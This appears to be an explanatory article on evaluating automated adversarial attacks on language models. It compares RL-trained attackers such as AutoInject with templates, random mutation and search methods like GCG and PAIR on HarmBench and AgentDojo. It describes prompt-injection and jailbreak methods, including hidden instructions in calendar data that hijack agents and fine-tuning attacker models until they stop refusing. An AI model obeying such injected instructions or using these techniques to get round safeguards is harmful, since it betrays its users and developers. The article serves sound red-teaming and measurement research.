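# Do learned adversarial attackers beat hand-written templates? How to run the comparison

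## Attackers, targets and the attack success rate

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input that makes the model act against the wishes of its developers or users. Developers and academic researchers create such inputs to find weaknesses before someone exploits them, a practice called red teaming. People wrote most of the early attacks by hand. Researchers have since automated much of the work, using programs that search for an effective text and language models trained to write one. A paper on a trained attacker usually reports how often it succeeds and compares that with the result for something simpler, often a hand-written text. Whether the difference measures the value of the training depends on how the researchers ran the comparison.

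### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The target is the model or agent under attack, and a goal is one thing the attacker tries to make it do. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a chatbot refuses to print the full lyrics of a copyrighted song and a user rewords the request until it prints them, the user has jailbroken the chatbot. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who types directly into the model.

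In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The target is an agent, a language model that uses tools such as an email account or a calendar, and the attacker hides an instruction in data that the agent will read during its task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contains an instruction to email a friendly greeting to a stranger, and the agent sends the email. This can happen because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the calendar entry as a single sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but the architecture doesn't enforce a separation between instructions and data.

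Jailbreaking and prompt injection also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreak can succeed with many different cooperative answers. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that an injection has to produce one particular tool call with the correct arguments, so making the target more compliant in general is only loosely related to success.

### From the bare request to the search attack

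Attackers differ in how much they adapt to the target. The least adaptive method is to send the goal unchanged, which is worth testing because some models comply. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) sent unmodified harmful requests to a range of models. Zephyr 7B, an open model whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, complied with 83% of the standard requests, while Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none.

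A template is a fixed, hand-written text with a slot for the attacker's goal. It doesn't change in response to what the target does, but it may include a little knowledge about the target. For example, the strongest template that *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested on GPT-4o presents the attacker's goal as a job to finish before the user's own, and it can address both the model and the user by name. It succeeded in 45.8% of cases with generic forms of address, 47.7% with both correct names, and about 23% with a wrong name.

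A prompted attacker is a language model instructed to write attacks but not trained to do so. In the simplest version, it writes its attempts without seeing the target's answers. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the model used. Hofer and colleagues used prompted models inside a larger search procedure and found that more capable models wrote more effective injections, while some safety-trained models refused to write them.

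Search attacks revise the text using the target's responses or its gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. They don't change any model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Three search attacks appear in almost every comparison.

- Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a request and keeps swapping single tokens so that an agreeable opening to the answer becomes more probable. It uses gradients to shortlist the swaps and then tests them exactly, so it needs the weights of the target or of a stand-in model.
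- Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, proposed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacker model reads all of this before it tries again. PAIR needs only the ability to send the target text and read the reply.
- Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), where the attacker model writes several variants in each round and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The best-scoring survivors seed the next round, and PAIR amounts to a single chain of this tree.

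### How an attacker learns

A learned attacker is a model whose weights researchers have updated, usually by reinforcement learning, so that it produces successful attacks. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward. AutoInject, the system that Chen and colleagues built for prompt injection, is a clear example. Its attacker is a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which writes a suffix to follow a plain statement of the goal. Training repeats a short loop:

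1. The attacker model reads the goal and the user's task and writes a group of K different suffixes.
2. The experimenters plant each suffix in the data of a simulated environment and let the target agent work through the user's task.
3. A program checks whether the agent carried out the goal. The reward combines that result with a check on whether the user's own task still got done, and with a second model's estimate of whether the suffix improves on the best one so far.
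4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group.
5. It then adjusts the attacker's weights, so that suffixes like the better ones become more probable and suffixes like the worse ones less so.

The loop stops when a suffix achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's task, or when the query budget runs out.

The comparison in step 4 is the heart of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. For attack number i with reward R_i, GRPO computes an advantage:

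$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

If one attack in a group of four succeeds, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attack therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update pushes the attacker towards the success three times as hard as it pushes away from any one failure. To keep updates small, the algorithm caps how much it credits a change in an attack's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, needs a separate learned model to predict it. *PISmith* (2026) notes that this difference reduces the computation GRPO needs.

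Under this formula, if all four attacks fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group about which attempt came closest. Most early groups against a well-defended target are like this. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero. AutoInject uses the second model's estimate to break the tie, since it can rank two failures. RL-Hammer, another learned attacker for prompt injection, trains against an undefended target and a defended one together, so that some attempts succeed from the start.

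### Where "learned" begins

Researchers do not agree on which attacks to call learned, and GCG is the main source of trouble. It has a loss function, gradients and hundreds of optimisation steps, all of which look like training. What it optimises, though, is a text x:

$$\min_{x}\; -\log p(\text{agreeable opening} \mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning optimises the weights θ of a model π that writes texts:

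$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x)]$$

GCG produces a string, while reinforcement learning produces a model that can write new strings for new goals. Zou and colleagues still describe GCG as training a suffix, which is partly justified because they optimise a single suffix over many requests and several open models, then try it on commercial models not used in the optimisation. Chen and colleagues group GCG, TAP and RL-Hammer as "optimization-based" attacks, whereas *PISmith* separates search from reinforcement learning. *AutoPI* (2026) counts an attacker as trained if its makers prepared it before the attack began. This includes both PIMiner, which collects a library of attack strategies in advance, and an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

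Counting an attacker as learned only if its weights are updated lets an experimenter isolate what the updates contribute, by running the same attacker model with the same prompt, feedback and budget but with its weights frozen. AutoInject is an odd case among the learned attackers. In its main experiments it trains on each pair of user task and goal separately and reports success on that same pair, so it behaves much like a search that stores its progress in weights. RL-Hammer, also a learned attacker, trains on one set of tasks and attacks others, so of the two, only its design tests whether the learning carries over to new tasks.

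### HarmBench and AgentDojo

Most comparisons run on a benchmark, a shared list of goals. The usual choice for jailbreaks is HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built because earlier papers had each used their own goals and scoring. Its 510 harmful requests, 400 text-only and 110 with an image, range from cybercrime and misinformation to reproducing copyrighted books and lyrics. Of these, 100 are for developing attacks and defences, and the other 410 are reserved for the final test. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model classifies each response as a success or a failure, except on the copyright requests, where a program looks for matching passages. An earnest attempt at the harmful task counts as a success even if the result is faulty, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model's safeguards hold, not how competent the model is.

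Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods. They left out the reinforcement-learning attacker they knew of because fine-tuning a separate attacker for every request would have taken too much compute. As a result, the best-known table of jailbreak results includes bare requests, templates, prompted attackers and many search methods, but no attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

AgentDojo does the same for prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated four settings where an agent might work: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools, a set of ordinary user tasks and a smaller set of attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 test cases in the first version, and the current version has more than 900. The attacker's text appears where outsiders could plausibly have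 put it, in an email body or on a web page.

AgentDojo scores attacks with programs that inspect the simulated world after the agent finishes, checking whether the email went out or the money moved. Its designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. This standard is stricter than HarmBench's, since a botched attempt counts as a failure. One travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was zero. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often try to follow the injection but fail to carry it out. A 40% success rate on AgentDojo therefore means something quite different from a 40% success rate on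 HarmBench.

### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a rule, a program, a model or a person. HarmBench's formal version counts individual attacks. For a goal y, attacks x_1 to x_N, a target f and a judge c that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

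The share of attacks that succeed equals the share of goals achieved when each goal gets one attempt (one-shot ASR), but the two can differ widely when one success in K attempts is enough to achieve a goal (best-of-K ASR). An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the judge.

Against Gemini-2.5-Flash, the learned attacker AutoInject had an attack success rate of 58%, and the best template had 24%. These rates describe what happened in the test, but they show that AutoInject is the superior method only if both estimate comparable quantities and estimate them well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a very similar pair of rates, 65% and 40%. It draws an analogy to clinical trials, where nobody would accept a new drug because its two-year survival rate beat the old drug's three-year rate.

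A template and a learned attacker differ in much more than training. AutoInject started from a language model that could already write, could try many suffixes on each goal and see the result each time, and had a second model grading its drafts. Each of these might raise the attack success rate with no change to the weights. Even a real effect of training can be narrower than it looks. On mathematics problems, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO made the majority answer among K samples right more often, but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of the K samples was right. If attacks behave the same way, a learned attacker would achieve in one try what its untrained starting model achieves in twenty, so training would matter far less to someone who gets twenty tries than to someone who gets one.

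## What each baseline controls for

A learned attacker usually has four advantages over a template: more attempts at each goal, information about how earlier attempts went, a language model's existing knowledge, and updated weights. Only the weight updates count as learning, but a 30-point gap between the two attacks could come from any of the four, so we can't identify the cause with a single baseline.

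Researchers can separate the causes by running other attacks that share some of the learned attacker's advantages but not all of them.

| Attack | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified request | (starting point) | How often the target complies without any persuasion |
| Best template | Unmodified request | The hand-written wording |
| Any of several templates | Best template | Extra attempts with different wordings |
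| Prompted attacker, one attempt | Best template | A language model's ability to write for the particular goal |
| Prompted attacker, many attempts | Prompted attacker, one attempt | Extra attempts |
| Frozen control with feedback | Prompted attacker, many attempts | Information about earlier attempts |
| Random mutation under the same reward | Frozen control | The language model's contribution to the search |
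| Learned attacker | Frozen control | Weight updates |

The frozen control is the learned attacker's starting model, run under the same conditions but without weight updates. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control for jailbreaks in *Red-TTT* and measured 55.9% without updates and 72.4% with them, at 120 attempts per goal. Random mutation has the same budget and reward as the learned attacker, but no language model writes its attacks. The gap between the two therefore reflects both the use of a language model and its training.

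An ablation removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. When an attack has two new components, the cleanest ablation tests the attack with neither component, with each alone and with both. *Red-Bandit* (2025) does this for an attacker that combines reinforcement learning with a rule for choosing among attack styles.

### How AutoInject spends 260 queries

Chen and colleagues ran six of the eight attacks in the table when they evaluated AutoInject. They left out the single attempt by a prompted attacker and the "any of several templates" count, and they didn't run all six on the same tasks.

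For each pair of user task and attacker goal, AutoInject can query the target at most 260 times. Its attacker model writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens in groups of eight. The reward is

$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\,r_{\text{pref}}$$

where r_sec records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and r_util whether it finished the user's task. The third term, r_pref, is the probability that a feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, assigns to the new suffix being better than the best one so far. Its weight γ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the budget and falls in steps to 0.1 by the halfway point. Early on, the feedback model's opinion can outweigh the result itself. A suffix that fails at both tasks but gets a preference of 0.9 earns 0.72, which is more than the 0.7 for achieving the attacker's goal alone with a preference of zero.

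The attacker model's prompt also contains example suffixes that Chen and colleagues got from Claude, a much larger model. During training, they noticed a family of nonsensical suffixes built around one liturgical word. The most successful of these, reused unchanged, worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs against Gemini-2.5-Flash. They suspect the family came from the examples in the prompt. If so, some of AutoInject's success comes from text that a frozen control would also receive.

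### Six templates against AutoInject

AutoInject reached 58.0% on Gemini-2.5-Flash with up to 260 queries per pair, while the best of six templates reached 23.6%. Chen and colleagues don't state how many attempts each template had, and they claim equal budgets only among the optimisation-based attacks. AgentDojo normally scores a single attempt, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). So the templates most likely had one attempt each.

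Repeating an attack can raise its success rate considerably. When CAISI ran the same attacks 25 times on five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition helps only if the target's answers vary. *Fair ASR* (2026) sets the target's temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so it runs each template once and reports a collection of K templates as an attack with K attempts. On a target with ordinary randomness, an experimenter could give each of the six templates 43 attempts, which would nearly match AutoInject's budget, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

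They also don't report how often at least one of the six templates worked, but that rate must lie between the best template's rate and the sum of all six rates. It would equal the sum only if no two templates worked on the same pair. The sums below are calculated from the published rates, all on the full benchmark.

| Target | Best template | Sum of six templates | Random mutation | AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
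| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.6% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 8.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.8% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 66.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

On both Gemini models and GPT-5-nano, AutoInject beats even the impossible best case for the templates, in which no two templates break the same pair. The comparison is nearly settled on GPT-4o-mini too. The six templates had 482 successes in total there and AutoInject had 478, so AutoInject wins if at least five of the templates' successes were on pairs that another template had already broken.

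On GPT-4.1-nano, we can't yet tell whether AutoInject's 48.0% beats the templates combined, because the share of cases where at least one template works could be anywhere from 20.5% to 66.5%. The templates almost certainly succeed on some of the same cases, which would put the share below that maximum. When Debenedetti and colleagues combined four templates against GPT-4o, counting a case as a success if any of them worked, the rate rose by about 10 points over the best single template. A similar gain on GPT-4.1-nano would give about 30%, well short of AutoInject's rate, but that is a guess based on a different model. Chen and colleagues ran a paired significance test, so they have the result for every pair and could get the exact figure by counting the pairs where at least one template worked.

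Even if AutoInject clearly beat all six templates, it would have had as many as 260 attempts to their six. This result would show that AutoInject is a better attack than trying the standard list, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't show why.

It is also unclear which text the learned suffix follows. The main text describes AgentDojo's plain statement of the goal, but an appendix prints a longer wrapper that closely resembles the Important Instructions template. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the plain statement succeeds on 0.5% of pairs, while Important Instructions succeeds on 23.6%, the highest rate of the six templates. If the appendix is right, the attack already contains the best template and starts from a success rate of roughly 23.6%. The most informative baseline would then be that template repeated 260 times with no suffix.

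### The Claude column

Chen and colleagues list a sixth target, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where AutoInject reached 12.6% and the best template 5.7%. To save money, they ran this target only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which make 144 pairs. With 144 pairs, every rate has to be a multiple of about 0.69 points, but the four non-zero template rates (1.16%, 3.37%, 1.05% and 5.69%) are not. They match 11, 32, 10 and 54 successes out of 949, so the templates appear to have run on the full benchmark and AutoInject on banking alone.

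The choice of tasks could account for the whole difference. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of the banking pairs but only 11.5% of the full set, a threefold difference. The Claude column can't be used to compare AutoInject with templates until someone reruns the templates on the banking tasks. The random-mutation result for Claude, 7.64%, matches 11 out of 144, so that comparison seems to use the same tasks for both attacks. AutoInject had about 18 successes and random mutation had 11.

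### Search without a trained model

For the random-mutation control, Chen and colleagues kept AutoInject's reward and query budget but removed the attacker model. The program takes the best suffix so far, replaces 30% of its tokens at random, and keeps the new version if it earns a higher reward. The feedback model still contributes to the reward, but no language model writes the suffixes.

Random mutation reached 45.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, 24.5 points above the best template and only 2.9 below AutoInject. On GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, its lead over the best template is more than four fifths of AutoInject's. Many attempts and a usable score are therefore enough to get most of AutoInject's lead on these models, without a language model that writes attacks or any weight updates.

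On the other two targets, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-nano, random mutation gets only about a third of the way from the best template to AutoInject. The gap between random mutation and AutoInject on Gemini-2.5-Flash, 24 points, is the largest in the table. It may be unreliable, though, because Chen and colleagues report exactly the same rate for random mutation, 34.04%, on both Gemini models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

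Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with evolutionary search, which keeps a varied population of suffixes and has a language model produce new ones from them. Nasr and colleagues published a strong attack of this type in 2025 but did not release the code, so Chen's team rebuilt it from the description. They gave it the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator, the same critic and the same 260 queries as AutoInject. The two methods performed about equally on two open models with about 4 billion parameters, at 40.0% against 42.5% on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% each on Gemma3-4B. On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, evolutionary search reached 13.9% and AutoInject 36.6%.

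Matching the generator was the right choice for comparing algorithms, but it made the baseline much weaker than the published attack, which used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write its suffixes, had 800 queries, and could read the target's full output. The 13.9% is therefore weak evidence of how AutoInject would compare with the published attack.

### The frozen control on an easy and a hard target

Only the ablation on the banking tasks isolates the effect of the weight updates. Chen and colleagues switched the training and the feedback model on and off independently, against an easy-to-attack target and a hard one.

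| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen weights, no feedback model | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Frozen weights, feedback model | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Trained, no feedback model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained, feedback model | 97.7% | 36.6% |

The top row is a prompted attacker sampled repeatedly. Against GPT-4.1-nano, a small untrained model with a budget of 260 queries breaks 90.5% of pairs. It needn't be a good attacker to do this. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 260 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report a success rate for single attempts, so these results don't show how much of the 90.5% comes from the quality of the attempts and how much from their number. Either way, no method could have added more than 9.5 points.

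The untrained attacker fails far more often on GPT-5-nano, and the full system doubles its success rate there. Chen and colleagues conclude that training is essential against robust models. The effect is larger on this harder target in percentage points and as a ratio of successes, but smaller as a share of failures removed. Training and feedback together removed about three quarters of the remaining failures on GPT-4.1-nano (from 9.5% to 2.3%) but only about a quarter on GPT-5-nano (from 82.6% to 63.4%). So the ablation doesn't establish that learning generally has a stronger effect on hard targets. It does show that an evaluator who wants to know whether GPT-4.1-nano is vulnerable would get the same answer without training, whereas on GPT-5-nano the untrained attacker would miss more than half of the pairs that AutoInject can break.

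The two components also depend on each other. On GPT-5-nano, the feedback model adds 2.1 points to the frozen attacker and training adds 7.6 points without the feedback model, but together they add 19.2. This fits how GRPO works, because the feedback model can break the tie when every suffix in a group fails. The feedback model affects a frozen attacker only through the "best so far" suffix in the attacker's prompt, and an attacker this small may not be able to make much use of it.

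On the same tasks and target, the other controls, random mutation and evolutionary search, reached 16.0% and 13.9%, close to the frozen attackers' 17.4% and 19.4%. On this target, having an untrained language model write the suffixes was hardly better than changing tokens at random. The four methods use the budget in quite different ways, but none updates weights and all had similar success rates. This is the best evidence in the paper that learning itself contributes something.

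The experiment still covers only one target and 144 pairs, and the settings list a single random seed. The 95% intervals for the untrained attacker (12–24%) and the full system (29–45%) do not overlap. The interval for training without the feedback model (19–33%) overlaps with those of both frozen versions, so the value of training on its own is much less certain.

### What the weight updates change

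A frozen control shows whether training helped, and comparing its attacks with the trained attacker's can suggest how. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning produced attackers that were more successful than their starting model, Qwen3-8B. On average, though, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers.

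Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured a much larger narrowing. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in three separate runs, alongside a defender that was also learning, and compared how widely the attacker's attempts at the same goal varied before and after. After 24 updates, the attacks kept only 61% to 63% of their original variety, while the attacker's success kept rising. The experiment rewarded only success, so the attacker earned no extra reward for keeping several methods once one worked.

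This kind of narrowing is one reason training may help less as the number of attempts grows, as the *DeepSeekMath* results suggest. Comparing a trained attacker with a frozen control at only one attempt can therefore overstate how much training helps a persistent attacker, while comparing them only at hundreds of attempts can hide a real gain.

### How capable the attacker model is

Comparing a learned attacker with a different, weaker prompted model mixes the effect of training with the effect of general ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much the attacker model matters. It tests four jailbreak methods, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 combinations of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals. It measures general ability with MMLU-Pro,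 a broad multiple-choice exam for language models.

Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded more often, almost in a straight line. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed that of the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues summarise both effects in a single number, the capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t:

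$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For each target they fitted the success rate to this gap, using the same transformation for the success rate as for the scores. The median fit is

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} \approx 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

When attacker and target both score 50%, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, roughly the strongest in the study, would reach about 51% against the same target. Neither attacker was trained to write attacks, yet the second one's success rate is 20 points higher, a difference as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to learning. The formula describes a trend across models, and four early Llama models were much more robust than it predicts.

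Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo, PAIR and TAP the same query budget and found that Crescendo, an attack that works up to its goal over several turns of conversation, did worse overall than the other two. They attribute its original success to GPT-4, the capable model its inventors used as the attacker.

The same problem arises with learned attackers, and it gets worse as the starting model gets larger. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) started as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. The informative control is GPT-5.5 without that training, given the same instructions, tools and budget. A template or a small prompted model would be almost useless as a control.

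A strong model can also make the untrained attacker look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an attack in which a prompted language model revises injections over several rounds. With equal target budgets and no defence, it succeeded in 52.4% of cases, against 23.1% for the best of four earlier attacks, two of which, RL-Hammer and PISmith, use reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that AutoDojo is a stronger attack than those four, but not that prompting beats training when both start from the same model. AutoDojo started partly from RL-Hammer's attacks, and the paper predicts that it would improve with a more capable model doing the revising.

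A safety-trained model may also refuse to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues "unlocked" their attackers by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. If someone trains an attacker from a model that refuses half the time and uses the original as the frozen control, the trained version could do much better just because it refuses less. The weight updates would have caused the improvement, but the model might not have learned anything about how to attack. Adding a control that is unlocked but not trained to attack would separate the effect of refusing less from the effect of learning to attack.

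### Baselines that are too weak

Templates go out of date. Against GPT-5-nano, the plain statement of the goal had the highest success rate of any template, 1.6%, and the five more elaborate templates did slightly worse. The standard list is therefore little better than no template at all against that model, and beating it shows only that the list is outdated.

CAISI showed how much a fresh red-teaming effort can raise the attack success rate. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office tasks. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model on a random subset of the user tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments. A learned attacker that scored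 50% on the same test would have far outperformed the existing attacks but fallen well short of a team of people who had studied the target.

Small mistakes in a template can have a similar effect. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a wrong name halves a template's success, so a researcher who reuses a text addressed to another model may be testing a weakened baseline. Choosing a template for its average performance across many models also weakens the baseline, though less severely. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 fixed jailbreaks on 15 open models. Learning which ones to use on each target raised the success rate by around 40% on models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with using the jailbreaks that were strongest on average.

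Search baselines also need tuning. Chen and colleagues tried four mutation rates for their random search on three targets. Results on GPT-5-nano ranged from 11.8% to 16.0%, and they used the 30% mutation rate, which was best or tied for best on all three targets. They did not tune their evolutionary search, because its inventors had not tuned it either. But AutoInject's learning rate and other settings were tuned for the two small open models, where it performed almost the same as evolutionary search. With equal tuning, evolutionary search might have beaten AutoInject on those models.

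### Baselines that are too strong

A researcher makes the opposite error by trying many templates on the test goals and reporting the highest success rate as if they had chosen that template beforehand. This overstates the template's strength because the highest rate is partly luck. Suppose six templates each have a true success rate of 20%, and the researcher tests each on 100 goals. Chance moves each measured rate by about 4 points, and if those errors are independent, the best of the six will show about 25% on average. An attacker who picked that template would get 20% on new goals.

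A baseline can count a goal as achieved when any of the six templates works. This is fair as long as the comparison counts all six attempts, because an attacker with six attempts can get that result.

Shukla and colleagues show how to choose a template without this bias. They divided their requests into 9,036 for exploration and 1,239 for the final test. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request would take more than 600,000 queries per target, so they used a bandit algorithm, which tries a few options at a time and gradually shifts towards those that succeed. In one version of the experiment, the algorithm stops learning before the final test, and they compare it with the single jailbreak that did best on the exploration requests, which an attacker could have picked in advance. In a second version, the algorithm keeps learning during the test, and they compare it with the best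 jailbreak over both sets of requests. That baseline is stronger than any an attacker could have, since identifying it requires the test results.

Chen and colleagues report results for all six templates on the test pairs, so quoting the best one for each target favours the templates. The size of this advantage depends on the number of goals and on how close the templates' rates are. With 949 pairs, it is small. Even on GPT-4.1-nano, where the top two templates are only 0.3 points apart, luck probably adds less than a point to the best template's rate.

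## Counting attempts and budgets

The amount a learned attacker gains just from making extra attempts depends on how the chance of success varies from goal to goal.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

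$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

A benchmark contains many goals, each with its own p. For G goals, the expected best-of-K ASR is the average of this quantity:

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[1-(1-p_g)^K\right]$$

The one-shot ASR is the average of the p_g, and it doesn't determine the best-of-K ASR. Three hypothetical attacks with the same one-shot ASR show how much their best-of-K ASR can differ at K = 260, AutoInject's limit on attempts.

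| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot ASR | Best-of-260 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 on every goal | 1% | 93% |
| 0.02 on half the goals, 0 on the rest | 1% | 50% |
| 1 on one goal in a hundred, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for a one-shot ASR of 1%. In the other direction, a best-of-260 ASR of 50% could come from any one-shot ASR between about 0.3% and 50%. So a reader with a one-shot figure for the template and a best-of-260 figure for the learned attacker can't convert either figure to match the other.

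The formula describes what a fixed baseline would gain from repetition alone, provided the target's responses vary. It doesn't apply to search attacks and learned attackers, because they revise their texts between attempts, which changes p.

### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced the Generation Exploitation jailbreak. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the target chooses each next token. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG.

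For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG optimised its suffix for 500 steps, then drew one response using the final suffix. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so Generation Exploitation would nearly always be credited with a success on a request that GCG would nearly always fail.

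The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which attack is better. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced during optimization and counting a goal as achieved if any of them works.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the decoding settings themselves made the target more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. The most important setting is temperature, and raising it makes the model more likely to choose less probable tokens. For this test, they used the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature.

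This can happen because temperature changes how successes are distributed across requests. Suppose that at a low temperature a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both the one-shot and the best-of-49 ASR are then 20%. If a higher temperature gives every request a 20% chance instead, the one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the best-of-49 ASR is almost 100%. The real shift was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which can be enough for a success in 49 attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot ASR rose with temperature too.

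### Asking again as a baseline

The simplest baseline for any best-of-K result is the unmodified request sent K times. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods. That study allowed the methods about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified request only once. With 50 responses per request at temperature 2.0, the unmodified requests reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

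Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The requests are a bigger problem, because a single unmodified attempt succeeded on 31% of them and some are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The result shows that a best-of-50 score on this list can't establish that a jailbreak method works better than no method, but it is weak evidence about requests that the target strongly tends to refuse.

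*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, with 100 HarmBench requests and a judge designed to produce few false positives. The results on Llama 3.1 8B include plain resampling and GCG after 250 optimisation steps.

| Attack | Responses per request | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified request | 50 | 46% |
| Unmodified request | 1,000 | 65% |
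| GCG | 1 | 37% |
| GCG | 50 | 79% |

An experimenter who compared 50 unmodified attempts with GCG's usual single response would conclude that GCG was worse than using no attack. With 50 responses each, GCG leads by 33 points, so equalising the number of responses doesn't always favour the simple method.

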